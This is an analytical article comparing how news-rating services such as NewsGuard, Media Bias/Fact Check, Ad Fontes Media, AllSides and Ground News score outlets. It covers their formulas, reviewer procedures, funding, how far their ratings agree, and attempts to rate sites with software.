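NewsGuard has rated more than 35,000 sources and aims to review each at least once a year. It says it has hired some 50 journalists as analysts, so each would have to review about 700 sources a year, or nearly three every working day. Some sources are copies of others at new web addresses, which saves time, but many of the yearly reviews are probably brief. The criteria set no minimum number of articles for an analyst to read.

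### Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check, founded by Dave Van Zandt, rates each outlet separately for bias, factual reporting and credibility. Under its *Methodology*, updated on 19 August 2026, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories. They may also look at ownership records, corrections and other organisations' reporting on the outlet. Contractors and volunteers can contribute research, but one primary editor decides the final ratings.

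The service introduced a new formula on 1 January 2025. For bias, the reviewer gives an outlet four scores from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and combines them:

bias = 0.35 × economic views + 0.35 × social views + 0.15 × balance of news reporting + 0.15 × editorials

In the service's example, an outlet scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social issues, −5 on news reporting and 0 on editorials. Its overall score is about −4.25, so it is rated "Left-Center". Outlets within 1.9 points of zero are rated "Least Biased", those 2 to 4.9 points away are Left-Center or Right-Center, those 5 to 7.9 points away are Left or Right, and those further out are extreme.

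The formula gives much more weight to the politics an outlet promotes than to the fairness of its news reporting, so "Least Biased" is not a direct measure of balance. If an outlet's news stories promoted only left-wing perspectives but it were neutral on everything else, it would score 0.15 × −10 = −1.5 and count as Least Biased. Few real outlets would fit that description, because one-sided news usually promotes one side's economic or social views.

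In December 2024, Media Bias/Fact Check was using its old method, which rated bias on wording and headlines, sourcing, story choice and political affiliation, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. The service applies the new formula when it first reviews or re-reviews an outlet, so outlets it has not revisited since 2024 keep their old ratings. It has no fixed schedule for repeat reviews. A researcher who downloads the whole database may therefore be comparing scores from two methods. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* reports 9,850 active sources.

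Factual reporting has its own scale, on which 0 is the best score and 10 the worst:

factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

| Factual score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 | Very High |
| 0.1–1.9 | High |
| 2.0–4.4 | Mostly Factual |
| 4.5–6.4 | Mixed |
| 6.5–8.4 | Low |
| 8.5–10 | Very Low |

Each failed fact check in the past five years adds one point to the first component, up to ten. Errors the outlet has corrected don't count. Reviewers can add cases of misinformation they find themselves, and an outlet that promotes conspiracy theories or pseudoscience gets at least five points.

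Fox News is an example of how much failed fact checks can affect a rating. In October 2026, Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 7.1, or "Low", and listed twelve failed fact checks. Two date from 2021 and may now be too old to count, but the other ten are enough for the maximum failed-fact-check score of 10, which adds 4.0 to the total. Sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness must account for the remaining 3.1. Without any points for failed fact checks, Fox News would have been rated "Mostly Factual".

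All twelve entries name either the Fox News television channel or one of two hosts, Sean Hannity and Jesse Watters. The rating also covers foxnews.com, so its readers see a label that depends heavily on what people said on air. Media Bias/Fact Check writes that Fox's news division generally reports factually. It names Bret Baier, who interviewed Jacob Coxon about the extinction warning, as one of the journalists who produce conventional news.

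Counting failures instead of measuring their rate also makes it hard to compare small and large outlets. An outlet with ten false claims gets the same penalty whether it publishes a hundred stories a year or a hundred thousand. Fact-checkers are also more likely to examine famous broadcasters, so an obscure website may have a clean record because nobody has checked it.

The credibility rating combines the other two ratings with an outlet's traffic and age. An outlet gets up to four points for factual reporting, three for lack of bias, two for traffic and one for being at least ten years old. It loses one or two points if its country restricts the press. An outlet with six points or more is rated "High Credibility", and Reuters gets all ten.

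Traffic and age can therefore contribute half of the six points an outlet needs for a high credibility rating, though neither is evidence of accuracy. In the service's example, the *Bangkok Post* gets one point for "Mixed" factual reporting, two for bias, two for traffic and one for age, but loses one for press freedom. Its total of five earns it a "Medium" rating. In a freer country, the same newspaper would apparently have been rated highly credible. A small partisan magazine with a "High" factual record could get three points for accuracy, one for bias and one for age, and also be rated "Medium".

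### Ad Fontes Media

Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles and broadcasts and builds outlet scores from them. Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew its Media Bias Chart as a hobby in 2016 and rated the first outlets alone. The company now has over 30 analysts, who have rated more than 94,600 items from about 4,770 sources, according to its *Methodology*.

Every item gets a reliability score from 0 to 64. Otero, Von Wald and colleagues (2024), in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, divide the scale like this:

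| Reliability | Type of content |
|---|---|
| 48–64 | Mainly fact reporting, with the highest scores for original reporting that others confirm |
| 32–48 | Analysis |
| 24–32 | Opinion |
| 16–24 | Content that probably omits an important part of the story |
| Below 16 | Misleading or false content |

The Ad Fontes reliability scale measures the type of article as well as its accuracy. An opinion column with no factual errors would normally score lower than a routine news report, because Ad Fontes values new facts that readers could not easily find elsewhere. A magazine of essays could therefore score lower than a wire service even if it is no less accurate.

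Ad Fontes's bias scale runs from −42 on the left to +42 on the right. Positions on the scale are defined by comparison with elected American politicians, so the line between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" bias falls where each main party's typical leaders stand. If a party's positions shift, the same article could get a different score a few years later. A score in the middle isn't necessarily best, since an article can get one by being factual, by quoting two extremes equally, or by arguing for centrism.

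The published description of the bias categories appears to contain a mistake. Otero and colleagues divide the scale into nine categories of 12 points each, which would require 108 points, but the scale has only 84. The earlier *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper* (Otero, 2021) had seven categories, which at 12 points each add up to 84. The company seems to have added two categories without updating the width of each.

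Three analysts usually rate each item together on a video call, one each from the left, center and right. Ad Fontes determines their politics from how they describe themselves, their answers on 18 policy issues, public quizzes and their colleagues' opinions. For an article, the procedure is:

1. Each analyst reads it alone and scores its reliability and bias, considering, for example, whether its claims are true, whether the headline matches the text, what language it uses and what it omits.
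2. The group compares scores. If they are within eight points of one another on both scales, Ad Fontes averages them.
3. If they are further apart, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores.
4. If they still can't get within eight points, a second panel rates the article.

For instance, reliability scores of 38, 42 and 46 would give an average of 42 without discussion, but scores of 34, 42 and 46 would need discussion first because the lowest and highest are 12 points apart.

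Discussion can help analysts notice something one of them missed. But once they have heard each other's arguments, their scores are no longer independent, so close agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable. Otero and colleagues put the typical spread between analysts at about three points but don't say whether they measured it before or after discussion.

Ad Fontes then combines the article scores into a weighted average for the outlet. Articles with reliability scores below 24 count more heavily, and the extra weight grows as the score falls, because Ad Fontes thinks an outlet shouldn't be able to make up for false stories by publishing many accurate ones. Strongly biased articles also count more towards the outlet's bias score. The exact weights are a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can reproduce an outlet's score from the published article scores.

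Suppose an outlet has 19 articles that score 45 and one that scores 11. The simple average is 43.3. If the low-scoring article counted three times, the average would be 40.4. The real weight could be higher or lower than three.

Even a highly regarded outlet can get a low score on a single item. Ad Fontes Media's *AP* lists 25 recent items from the Associated Press, and 22 of them score between 37 and 48. But a report about Palestinian and Israeli soccer officials refusing to shake hands scored 11.0, and an investigation into China's pursuit of a former official scored 57.3.

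The company chooses articles for their prominence, on the grounds that publishers often feature opinionated pieces to attract readers. This is a reasonable way to capture what people see, but the score then describes only an outlet's most visible work, and an investigation that is harder to find on the site is less likely to count.

Ad Fontes rates at least 15 articles from a website, or three episodes of a podcast or television programme, and adds more if the scores vary widely. On average it has rated about 20 items per source, and since the biggest outlets have several hundred, many of the others must be close to the minimum. Otero and colleagues write that a source with even 5% inaccurate or fabricated content is "highly unreliable". If 5% of an outlet's articles were inaccurate or fabricated, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

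But larger samples include old articles, which can hide recent changes. The 25 latest items on Ad Fontes Media's *Fox News Website Bias and Reliability* average 28.1 for reliability, but the website's overall score is 33.8. Ad Fontes gives extra weight to bad articles, which can only lower the overall score, so the older articles must have scored better. Fox's website may have become less reliable, or the analysts may have picked more opinion columns recently. Ad Fontes has begun to phase out scores more than five years old. According to the 2024 paper, it adds at least five articles a month for each of its top 50 sources, and at least 12 a year for each of the top 1,000.

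Ad Fontes has also trained software on its analysts' ratings. By December 2024 the software was scoring more than 120,000 articles a day, and its scores differed from the human panels' by about four points on average. The company sells these scores to businesses, but its public chart uses only human ratings.

### AllSides

AllSides rates only political bias. It says it does not rate accuracy "because we're not a Ministry of Truth". Its scale runs from −6 on the left to +6 on the right. Outlets less than one point from zero are rated Center, those at least one but less than three points away are Lean Left or Lean Right, and those three or more points away are Left or Right.

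AllSides has rated over 2,400 sources, according to its *Media Bias*. It usually considers only online written material, and it rates some outlets' news and opinion sections separately.

In a blind survey, AllSides asks ordinary Americans to rate the bias of an outlet's headlines and articles with the outlet's name and branding removed. Participants first describe their own politics, and AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then across the groups. Hiding the name helps because people who know that an article came from Fox News or the *New York Times* may rate the brand instead of the text. But participants see only a small selection of articles and no photographs.

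In an editorial review, six to nine trained reviewers from the left, center and right examine an outlet's homepage, headlines and articles, sometimes from the past six months. They look for slant, sensationalism, opinion presented as fact, and a choice of stories that favours one side. They discuss what they find, and then each gives the outlet a numerical score.

In February 2026, AllSides (2026) announced a faster type of editorial review. Staff collect material from an outlet's homepage over several days and randomly select 15 headlines and seven full articles. Six reviewers then rate each item independently, and articles count for more than headlines. Random selection makes it harder for reviewers to look for examples that confirm their impressions, and independent rating prevents them from swaying one another.

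AllSides first used this method on The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump, and moved it from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57. All six reviewers, including the two on the right, placed it left of center. The articles they cited attacked Trump's foreign policy, immigration policy and habits. The rating is defensible as a description of how the articles read, but anyone who sorted outlets by label would have put The Bulwark on the right before the review and on the left after it.

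Some outlets have had only an independent review, in which a single AllSides reviewer reaches a general conclusion. Readers can vote on whether they agree with a rating, but the votes only prompt AllSides to review it again. AllSides reports its confidence in each rating as low, medium or high, depending on how many methods it has used and how well the results match. It has no fixed timetable for reviews.

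The results don't always match. AllSides' *Fox News Digital* records these ratings of Fox's online news:

| Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Blind survey | 1.08, Lean Right |
| January 2024 | Editorial review | 3.2, Right |
| April 2024 | Blind survey | 1.91, Lean Right |
| May 2024 | Editorial review | 3.88, Right |
| May 2025 | Blind survey | 4.35, Right |

After the April 2024 survey, the six-person panel overruled the 394 participants. This is hard to reconcile with AllSides' claim that its ratings reflect the average judgement of all Americans. But the panel could also consider Fox's choice of stories and its homepage, which the survey left out. In January, reviewers had found homepage photographs with captions such as "SHAME ON YOU", and they thought the text of the articles was often much milder. This difference in evidence doesn't explain why the 2025 survey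 produced the highest score of all, which could reflect a change at Fox or just a different selection of articles.

AllSides now combines its reviews into a weighted average, which is 3.27 for Fox. An outlet's label can change even when its average barely moves. In May 2026 the Associated Press went from −3.02 to −2.93, which moved it from Left to Lean Left. The AllSides article *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) says AP has been near the boundary for years, with individual results since late 2024 ranging from −3.72 to −2.03. A change of 0.09 points is too small to show that AP's reporting changed.

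That review also shows why AllSides balances its panels. The four reviewers from the center and right all rated AP as Left, while the two from the left rated it Lean Left. The six ratings averaged −2.98, just inside Lean Left, but without the two reviewers from the left, the panel would have rated AP as Left.

### Ground News

Ground News collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets and groups those about the same event. Beside each story it shows the share of outlets on the left, in the center and on the right. It takes these labels from AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check. In January 2026, Ground News' *News from Fox News* listed the outlet's three ratings as Right, Lean Right and Right, and their average as Right.

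Ground News takes its factuality labels from Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check, since AllSides doesn't rate accuracy, and charges for access to most of them. *The Business of Balance* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) objects that most readers therefore see only which way the coverage leans, not how accurate the outlets are.

Ground News averages the ratings of AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check, which reduces the influence of any one service's mistakes but doesn't add an independent rating. The average can also hide disagreement between the services. In September 2025, Ground News counted AP as left-leaning, although Ad Fontes places it in the middle.

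The left-right display classifies an article by its publisher, regardless of its content. If a right-leaning website reprints an AP report, the same text can count once as left-leaning and once as right-leaning. This is especially a problem for stories like Coxon's resignation, where many outlets ran AP's text under their own headlines.

### Current ratings of four outlets

These are the latest ratings available as of 5 December 2026 for three outlets that covered the September warnings. Brackets show the month of the rating or of the page copy that shows it.

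| Outlet | Ad Fontes reliability (0–64) | Ad Fontes bias (−42 to +42) | Media Bias/Fact Check factual score (0 is best) | Media Bias/Fact Check bias (−10 to +10) | AllSides bias (−6 to +6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 44.30 (August 2026) | −2.59, Middle | 0.8, High (April 2026) | −2.1, Left-Center | −2.93, Lean Left (May 2026) |
| Fox News | 33.82, website only (December 2026) | 11.42, Skews Right | 7.1, Low (October 2026) | 7.8, Right | 3.27, Right, online news only (June 2026) |
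| *New York Times* | 40.85 (July 2026) | −7.82, Skews Left | High (August 2026) | Left-Center | Lean Left, news only (April 2024) |

The *New York Times* scores come from Ad Fontes Media's *The New York Times Bias and Reliability* and from the newspaper's pages at Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides. The AllSides label for the *Times* is more than two years old and may have changed. AP's factual and bias scores come from Media Bias/Fact Check's *Associated Press (AP News)*. The fourth outlet is NBC News, whose evening newscast the conservative site NewsBusters accused of spreading hysteria about AI. AllSides' *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025* rated NBC News Lean Left in December 2025.

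NewsGuard sells access to its scores, so fewer are public. NewsBusters reported that NewsGuard cut the *New York Times* from 100 to 87.5 in February 2024 for not handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly. That criterion is worth 12.5 points, which matches the reported drop. NewsGuard may have changed the score since then.

Ad Fontes considers reliability scores above 36 generally good and scores below 24 generally problematic. AP and the *New York Times* score above 36. Fox's website scores between 24 and 36, a range where outlets may publish a lot of opinion or vary greatly in quality.

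Zero also means something different on each bias scale. Ad Fontes bases it on where American politicians stand, Media Bias/Fact Check on a list of ideologies from communism to radical laissez-faire capitalism, and AllSides on how people across the American political spectrum perceive the articles. AP can therefore be in the middle on one scale and close to Left on another without either service having made an error.

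### Who pays for the ratings

None of the four services that produce ratings describes charging outlets for an ordinary rating, and NewsGuard explicitly forbids it as a conflict of interest. NewsGuard sells subscriptions to readers for $4.95 a month and licenses its data to technology platforms, advertisers, researchers and AI companies. Its sales to AI companies are relevant when the subject is AI coverage, but they are not evidence that customers influence the scores. NewsGuard currently receives no American government money and has signed no government contracts since 2021.

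Ad Fontes raised about $32,000 from its first crowdfunding campaign and over $350,000 from a later investment campaign. It now sells data to advertisers, educators and other customers, and some news organisations have asked it to audit their content. Outlets with a reliability score of at least 36 and a bias score of less than 12 points in either direction can display its "Reliable News Source" badge for free, according to Ad Fontes Media's *Certified Reliable News Sources*.

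Media Bias/Fact Check asks readers for donations and sells an ad-free version of its site. InfluenceWatch quotes the site as saying it takes no money from corporations, foundations or political parties. AllSides lets researchers use its ratings for free but requires companies to buy a licence. Its chief operating officer told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that AllSides was not yet profitable.

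Ground News relies on subscription fees, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Ground News*. Otero told CJR that Ground News pays Ad Fontes for ratings. AllSides said that Ground News used its ratings without formal permission or payment, and Van Zandt said that Media Bias/Fact Check had no agreement with the company either. Ground News declined to comment on these relationships.

| Service | Unit rated | Raters | Scale | What counts as good | Who pays |
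|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Whole website or other news source | Journalists, with review by senior editors | 0 to 100 | 75 or more is generally credible; below 60 is unreliable | Companies and researchers that license the data; individual subscribers |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Whole outlet, sometimes including its television channel | Reviewers, with one editor deciding | Factuality 0 (best) to 10; bias −10 to +10 | A factual score below 2; at least 6 credibility points | Donors, ad-free subscribers and advertisers |
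| Ad Fontes Media | Articles and episodes, which it combines into an outlet score | Panels of left, center and right analysts | Reliability 0 to 64; bias −42 to +42 | Reliability above 36 | Advertisers, educators and other data customers; early crowdfunding |
| AllSides | An outlet's online writing, sometimes with news and opinion separate | Survey participants and mixed political panels; sometimes one reviewer | Bias −6 to +6 | No measure of accuracy | Companies that license the ratings |
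| Ground News | Whole outlet | None of its own | Averaged bias and factuality labels | A high factuality label | Subscribers |

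## How far the ratings agree

Rating services largely agree about which websites publish fabricated news, but there is less evidence that they agree about how ordinary newspapers and broadcasters compare. Their scores correlate strongly across thousands of sites, partly because many of those sites are so unreliable that any careful rater would give them a failing score. The services publish much less about whether two of their own reviewers would give the same outlet the same score.

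### Agreement within a service

Ad Fontes Media publishes the most about how far ratings agree. The Media Research Center, the conservative group that runs NewsBusters, accused the company of making its analysts conform to a single mindset, so that they arrive at the same score "99% of the time". Ad Fontes's founder, Vanessa Otero, replied in *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* that 99% is how often the analysts' scores fall within eight points of one another.

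The eight-point margin is generous, since the reliability scale has eight categories of eight points each. Two analysts would count as agreeing even if one scored an article 31, as opinion, and the other scored it 39, as analysis.

The 99% also includes agreement that analysts reach only after discussing their scores. Otero and colleagues report a standard deviation of about three points. If that figure describes the analysts' first scores, and those scores follow a bell curve, three analysts would score within eight points of each other on reliability for about 86% of articles, and on both reliability and bias for about 73% if disagreements on the two scales are unrelated. Discussion would then have to resolve nearly all the remaining disagreements to reach 99%. This estimate is rough because some articles are much harder to score than others.

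Ad Fontes has all its analysts rate certain items to measure how well they agree, but its methodology paper gives no coefficient such as kappa. Without one, the three-point spread between analysts is hard to interpret, because its importance depends on how much the articles themselves differ. If the articles' true scores had a standard deviation of ten points, disagreement between analysts would account for about 8% of the total variance (9 out of 109). If that standard deviation were only three points, disagreement would account for half. The same analysts could therefore be very consistent at telling wire reports from conspiracy theories but poor at ranking wire reports against each other.

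Otero argues that the ratings are valid because more than 65 analysts from across the political spectrum have produced similar results. But Ad Fontes doesn't count trainees' scores until large outliers are rare, which selects for agreement. Content analysts often do something similar. For *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation* (Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues, 2022), three coders practised on batches of posts until their agreement passed 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. Such training makes ratings more consistent, but not necessarily more valid.

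Otero wrote in 2021 that analysts in Ad Fontes's first large project, in 2019, had scored articles separately, and that most moved to live panels in 2020. The company could have analysts score the same articles both ways, which would show whether discussion corrects mistakes or mainly pulls analysts towards the most persuasive colleague. Neither of its methodology papers reports such a test.

AllSides is open about conflicts between its own methods. In AllSides' *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey* (2023), participants confirmed the existing rating of Fox News as Right, but they disagreed with three other labels:

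| Outlet | Label before the survey | Survey result | Label after editorial review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One America News | Right | Lean Right | Right |
| CNBC | Center | Lean Left (−1.35) | Center |
| Axios | Center | Lean Left (−2.35) | Lean Left |

The reviewers sided with the public on Axios and overruled it on the other two. CNBC was only 0.35 points outside the Center range, so keeping its label was defensible. But the final labels alone don't show that the two methods disagreed.

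Neither NewsGuard's nor Media Bias/Fact Check's description of its method gives a figure for how often two people working separately would reach the same verdict. NewsGuard's editors review each analyst's work, which can catch mistakes, but they see the analyst's verdict before forming their own. At Media Bias/Fact Check, one editor makes the final decision. Consistency matters especially at NewsGuard because an outlet earns either all of a criterion's points or none. If two analysts disagreed only about whether an outlet's false claims were serious enough to fail that criterion, their scores would be 22 points apart.

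### Six sets of expert ratings

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) made the main comparison between services in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They collected six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 websites in total, and converted every score to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Source of ratings | Sites rated | Share of the 11,520 |
|---|---|---|
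| NewsGuard | 8,178 | 71% |
| Lasser and colleagues, who merged several published lists | 4,767 | 41% |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | 28% |
| Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites | 1,388 | 12% |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | 2.5% |
| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 | 0.5% |

Lin and colleagues found correlations between pairs of sources ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, or from 0.32 to 0.90 when they compared only how the sources ranked the sites. They concluded that experts generally agree about the relative quality of news sites. The higher figures support that conclusion, but 0.32 is a weak correlation.

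The six sources are not fully independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low for credibility, so those two were bound to agree to some extent. Lin and colleagues also counted every site missing from the index as reliable, even if nobody had checked it. One conspiracy site, What Does It Mean, therefore got a perfect 1 from the index and 0 from the fact-checkers. Some of the comparisons also cover few sites. NewsGuard shared 1,691 sites with Media Bias/Fact Check but only 44 with the fact-checkers.

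Broniatowski and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard's and Media Bias/Fact Check's scores. They mentioned it in passing, to justify averaging the two in their study of health posts. They converted Media Bias/Fact Check's labels into percentages, from 100% for "Very High" to 0% for "Very Low", in steps of 20. A correlation of 0.81 means that one service's scores account for about two thirds of the variation in the other's (0.81 squared is 0.66).

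A few of the scores that Lin and colleagues published, from 2022, show what such correlations look like for individual sites:

| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
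| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The three services' scores for Fox News were within 0.04 of one another, but applying NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 to all of them would make Fox reliable according to Ad Fontes and unreliable according to the other two. Common Dreams, a progressive site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and a score near zero from the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers rated how much they trusted each site rather than scoring it on set criteria, which may have made them harsher on partisan sites.

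Lin and colleagues warn against using the same cut-off for every rating service. Of the fact-checkers' sites, 80% scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes' sites. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the 60 that the fact-checkers rated were hyperpartisan or published fake news.

### How Lin and colleagues built a combined score

Lin and colleagues also combined the ratings into a single score for each site:

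1. They assembled 16 columns of scores. Three of the six sources rate more than one quality, such as accuracy and lack of political bias, and the researchers added columns for the average and the minimum of these.
2. Most sites had no score in most columns, so a machine-learning program predicted the missing scores from the existing ones.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between sites as possible. It captured 68%.

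The resulting scores range from 1.00 for Reuters to 0.00 for Natural News, with the *New York Times* at 0.86 and Fox News at 0.53. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because of the company's licence terms, but including them makes little difference.

The combined score helps researchers cover many sites, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than the original correlations. Ad Fontes had rated only 2.5% of the sites, so nearly all of its column is predicted. Lin and colleagues ran simulations in which their method recovered missing scores fairly well. But they also filled in the data several times and kept the version in which the sources correlated most strongly, which favours agreement. Part of the 68% also arises because some columns are averages of others. Several columns measure lack of political bias, so an accurate but partisan site probably loses points.

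Fact-checkers at Science Feedback took the same approach on a larger scale with *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. Its sources include an academic ranking of universities, from which Science Feedback took 892 sites and counted each listing as a top score. Nobody had to read a university's news pages to produce these scores, though they may be reasonable for a list of trustworthy sites. Combining ratings evens out individual raters' quirks but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, leaves any bias they all share.

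### Why a high correlation can hide disagreement

Two services' ratings can correlate almost perfectly even if the services disagree about every outlet a typical reader would consider. In the invented example below, services A and B each use a scale from 0 to 100 to rate five mainstream outlets and five sites that fabricate stories.

| Mainstream outlet | A | B | Fabricating site | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
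| M1 | 80 | 88 | F1 | 4 | 10 |
| M2 | 84 | 94 | F2 | 8 | 4 |
| M3 | 88 | 82 | F3 | 10 | 12 |
| M4 | 92 | 92 | F4 | 12 | 16 |
| M5 | 96 | 84 | F5 | 16 | 8 |

Across all ten sites, the correlation between the two services' scores is 0.98. Among the five mainstream outlets, it is −0.31, so outlets that A rates higher tend to get lower scores from B. Service A puts M5 first, while B puts it fourth. The overall correlation is high because both services place a gap of about 80 points between the mainstream outlets and the other five, which is much larger than the differences within each group. Statisticians call the drop in correlation within a narrow group "restriction of range". Comparing ranks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, as the rank correlation is 0.75 for all ten sites and −0.30 for the mainstream five.

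The weak correlation among the mainstream outlets doesn't mean that either service is careless. Both consider all five outlets good, and their scores for any one outlet never differ by more than 12 points. If the outlets really are similar in quality, small errors are enough to change their order.

Real collections of ratings also contain many sites at the bottom of the scale. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, NewsGuard had rated more than 41% of over 5,000 sites as unreliable. It rated 88% of the sites on an academic list of fake news publishers as unreliable and 99% of the sites on a separate list of mainstream outlets as reliable. NewsGuard and the two lists therefore agree strongly about which sites are reliable, but these figures don't show how the mainstream outlets rank against each other.

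In one such reversal among Lin and colleagues' examples, Media Bias/Fact Check scored *USA Today* at 0.92 and the *Washington Post* at 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave them 0.73 and 1.00. A pair picked from a short table can't show how common such reversals are. The correlations in the completed data hardly changed when Lin and colleagues gave more weight to sites that many others link to, which is some evidence that obscure sites don't fully explain the high correlations. A direct test would calculate the correlations separately for outlets that every service considers acceptable.

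A small Italian comparison comes closer to that test. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compares NewsGuard's ratings of 31 outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk that a site will carry disinformation. The outlets came from a group that represents the Italian market by region, reach and politics, so few were obscure sites that make up stories.

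| | Index: unreliable | Index: reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **NewsGuard: unreliable** | 4 | 0 |
| **NewsGuard: reliable** | 7 | 20 |

The two organisations gave the same verdict on 24 of the 31 outlets, or 77.4%, which Pratelli and Petrocchi call good agreement. But NewsGuard rated 27 outlets as reliable and the index rated 20, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.42, well below the 0.61 needed for good agreement under the rule of thumb that Bland prefers. In all seven disagreements, NewsGuard rated the outlet as reliable and the index did not, which suggests that the index was stricter rather than random error by either organisation. A different cut-off might remove some of these disagreements.

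Pratelli and Petrocchi then matched the two sets of criteria to see where the ratings differed. The organisations mostly agreed on criteria about the articles themselves, such as sensational language. They disagreed about transparency, including whether an outlet publishes a statement of editorial independence or discloses its owners and funding. The researchers found this "very odd" and suspected that each organisation's reviewers worked differently. Both researchers had helped rate the outlets for the index, so they knew its procedure well but were not outside observers.

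### Does the choice of list matter?

Many researchers need only a list of unreliable sites, not a score for every outlet. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) tested how much their results depend on the list they choose. The choice matters for estimates of how much fake news there is, but makes fairly little difference to findings about which subjects unreliable sites cover. The study is often summarized as showing that the choice matters little, which overlooks the first result.

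Bozarth and colleagues gathered five lists of fake news sites from academics, the Daily Dot, PolitiFact and Media Bias/Fact Check. The lists contained 1,884 sites in total. About half of the sites appeared on only one list, and 5.7% appeared on all five.

This overstates the disagreement somewhat. The Daily Dot's list had only 175 sites, so no more than about 9% of the total could have appeared on all five. It had the least in common with Media Bias/Fact Check's list of 1,183, with a similarity of 0.08 (the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one). But that is still about 100 shared sites, more than half of the Daily Dot's list. A site may also be missing from a list because its compilers never looked at it, rather than because they judged it reliable.

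To see what difference this makes, Bozarth and colleagues analyzed roughly a million tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, posted around the 2016 election, that linked to news sites. They paired each fake news list with each of three lists of traditional outlets and ran the same analyses with each of the 15 combinations.

| Question | How much the answer depended on the lists |
|---|---|
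| What share of the links went to fake news sites? | Greatly: from under 3% to over 40% |
| Did the share rise during the general election campaign? | Not at all: it rose with every combination |
| Did scandals raise the share for a few days? | Greatly: it rose with some combinations and fell with others |
| Which topics did fake news sites stress more than traditional outlets? | Hardly: the direction was the same for all nine topics with a clear difference |

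Sites with a mixed record explain much of the range in the first row. When Bozarth and colleagues removed them, the share fell to between 1.3% and 20.1%. People shared these sites far more often than outright fabricators, so including or excluding them can change the result more than adding hundreds of obscure sites. The choice of traditional outlets made little difference to any of the results.

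A researcher measuring what share of articles about human extinction from AI come from unreliable outlets would face the same problem. One precaution is to repeat the analysis with more than one rating service. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* notes that past work found high agreement between lists, but it still uses both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check so that its results don't depend on one organisation's definition.

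### Ratings by software

Software can rate far more sites than people can. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to rate 7,523 of the sites on Lin and colleagues' list from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no information about a site. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts. Today's models are far more capable, so this result is a historical baseline. The prompt contained only a web address, so ChatGPT based its ratings on what it had absorbed about each site's reputation, without examining any articles.

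Ad Fontes instead uses software to rate the articles themselves. Otero and colleagues consider the software quite accurate because its average error is about four points, while human analysts' scores have a standard deviation of about three. But an average error and a standard deviation are not directly comparable. If analysts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three, their average distance from the middle is about 2.4 points, so the software is noticeably less precise than a typical analyst.

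A small average error also doesn't prove that software can judge an individual article. Ad Fontes uses the software only for outlets that its analysts have already rated. Most of AP's recent items scored between 37 and 48, so a program that gave every AP article a 44, without analyzing the text, would be within seven points on nearly all of them but 33 points off on the one that scored 11.

More accurate software still couldn't confirm the human ratings independently. If analysts always scored articles on amateurish-looking websites ten points too low, a program trained on their scores would learn the same error and so match them closely on new articles. A general language model raises a similar concern even if nobody trained it to rate news, because its training data may include the services' published ratings or articles that repeat them.

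Links between sites offer a different kind of evidence. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, mapped more than 900,000 connections among about 17,000 English-language news sites. They imagined a reader who moves from site to site by following links, gains a point on reaching a site known to be reliable, and loses one on reaching a site known to be unreliable. One of their methods scores each site by what this reader can expect to meet next:

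score of a site = sum over linked sites of (share of links) × (points for the linked site + γ × score of the linked site)

The factor γ is below 1, so sites further away count for less. If a site sent 80% of its links to a reliable site and 20% to an unreliable one, and neither of those linked to any other site, its score would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Other versions also count incoming links, so a site's score rises when reliable sites link to it.

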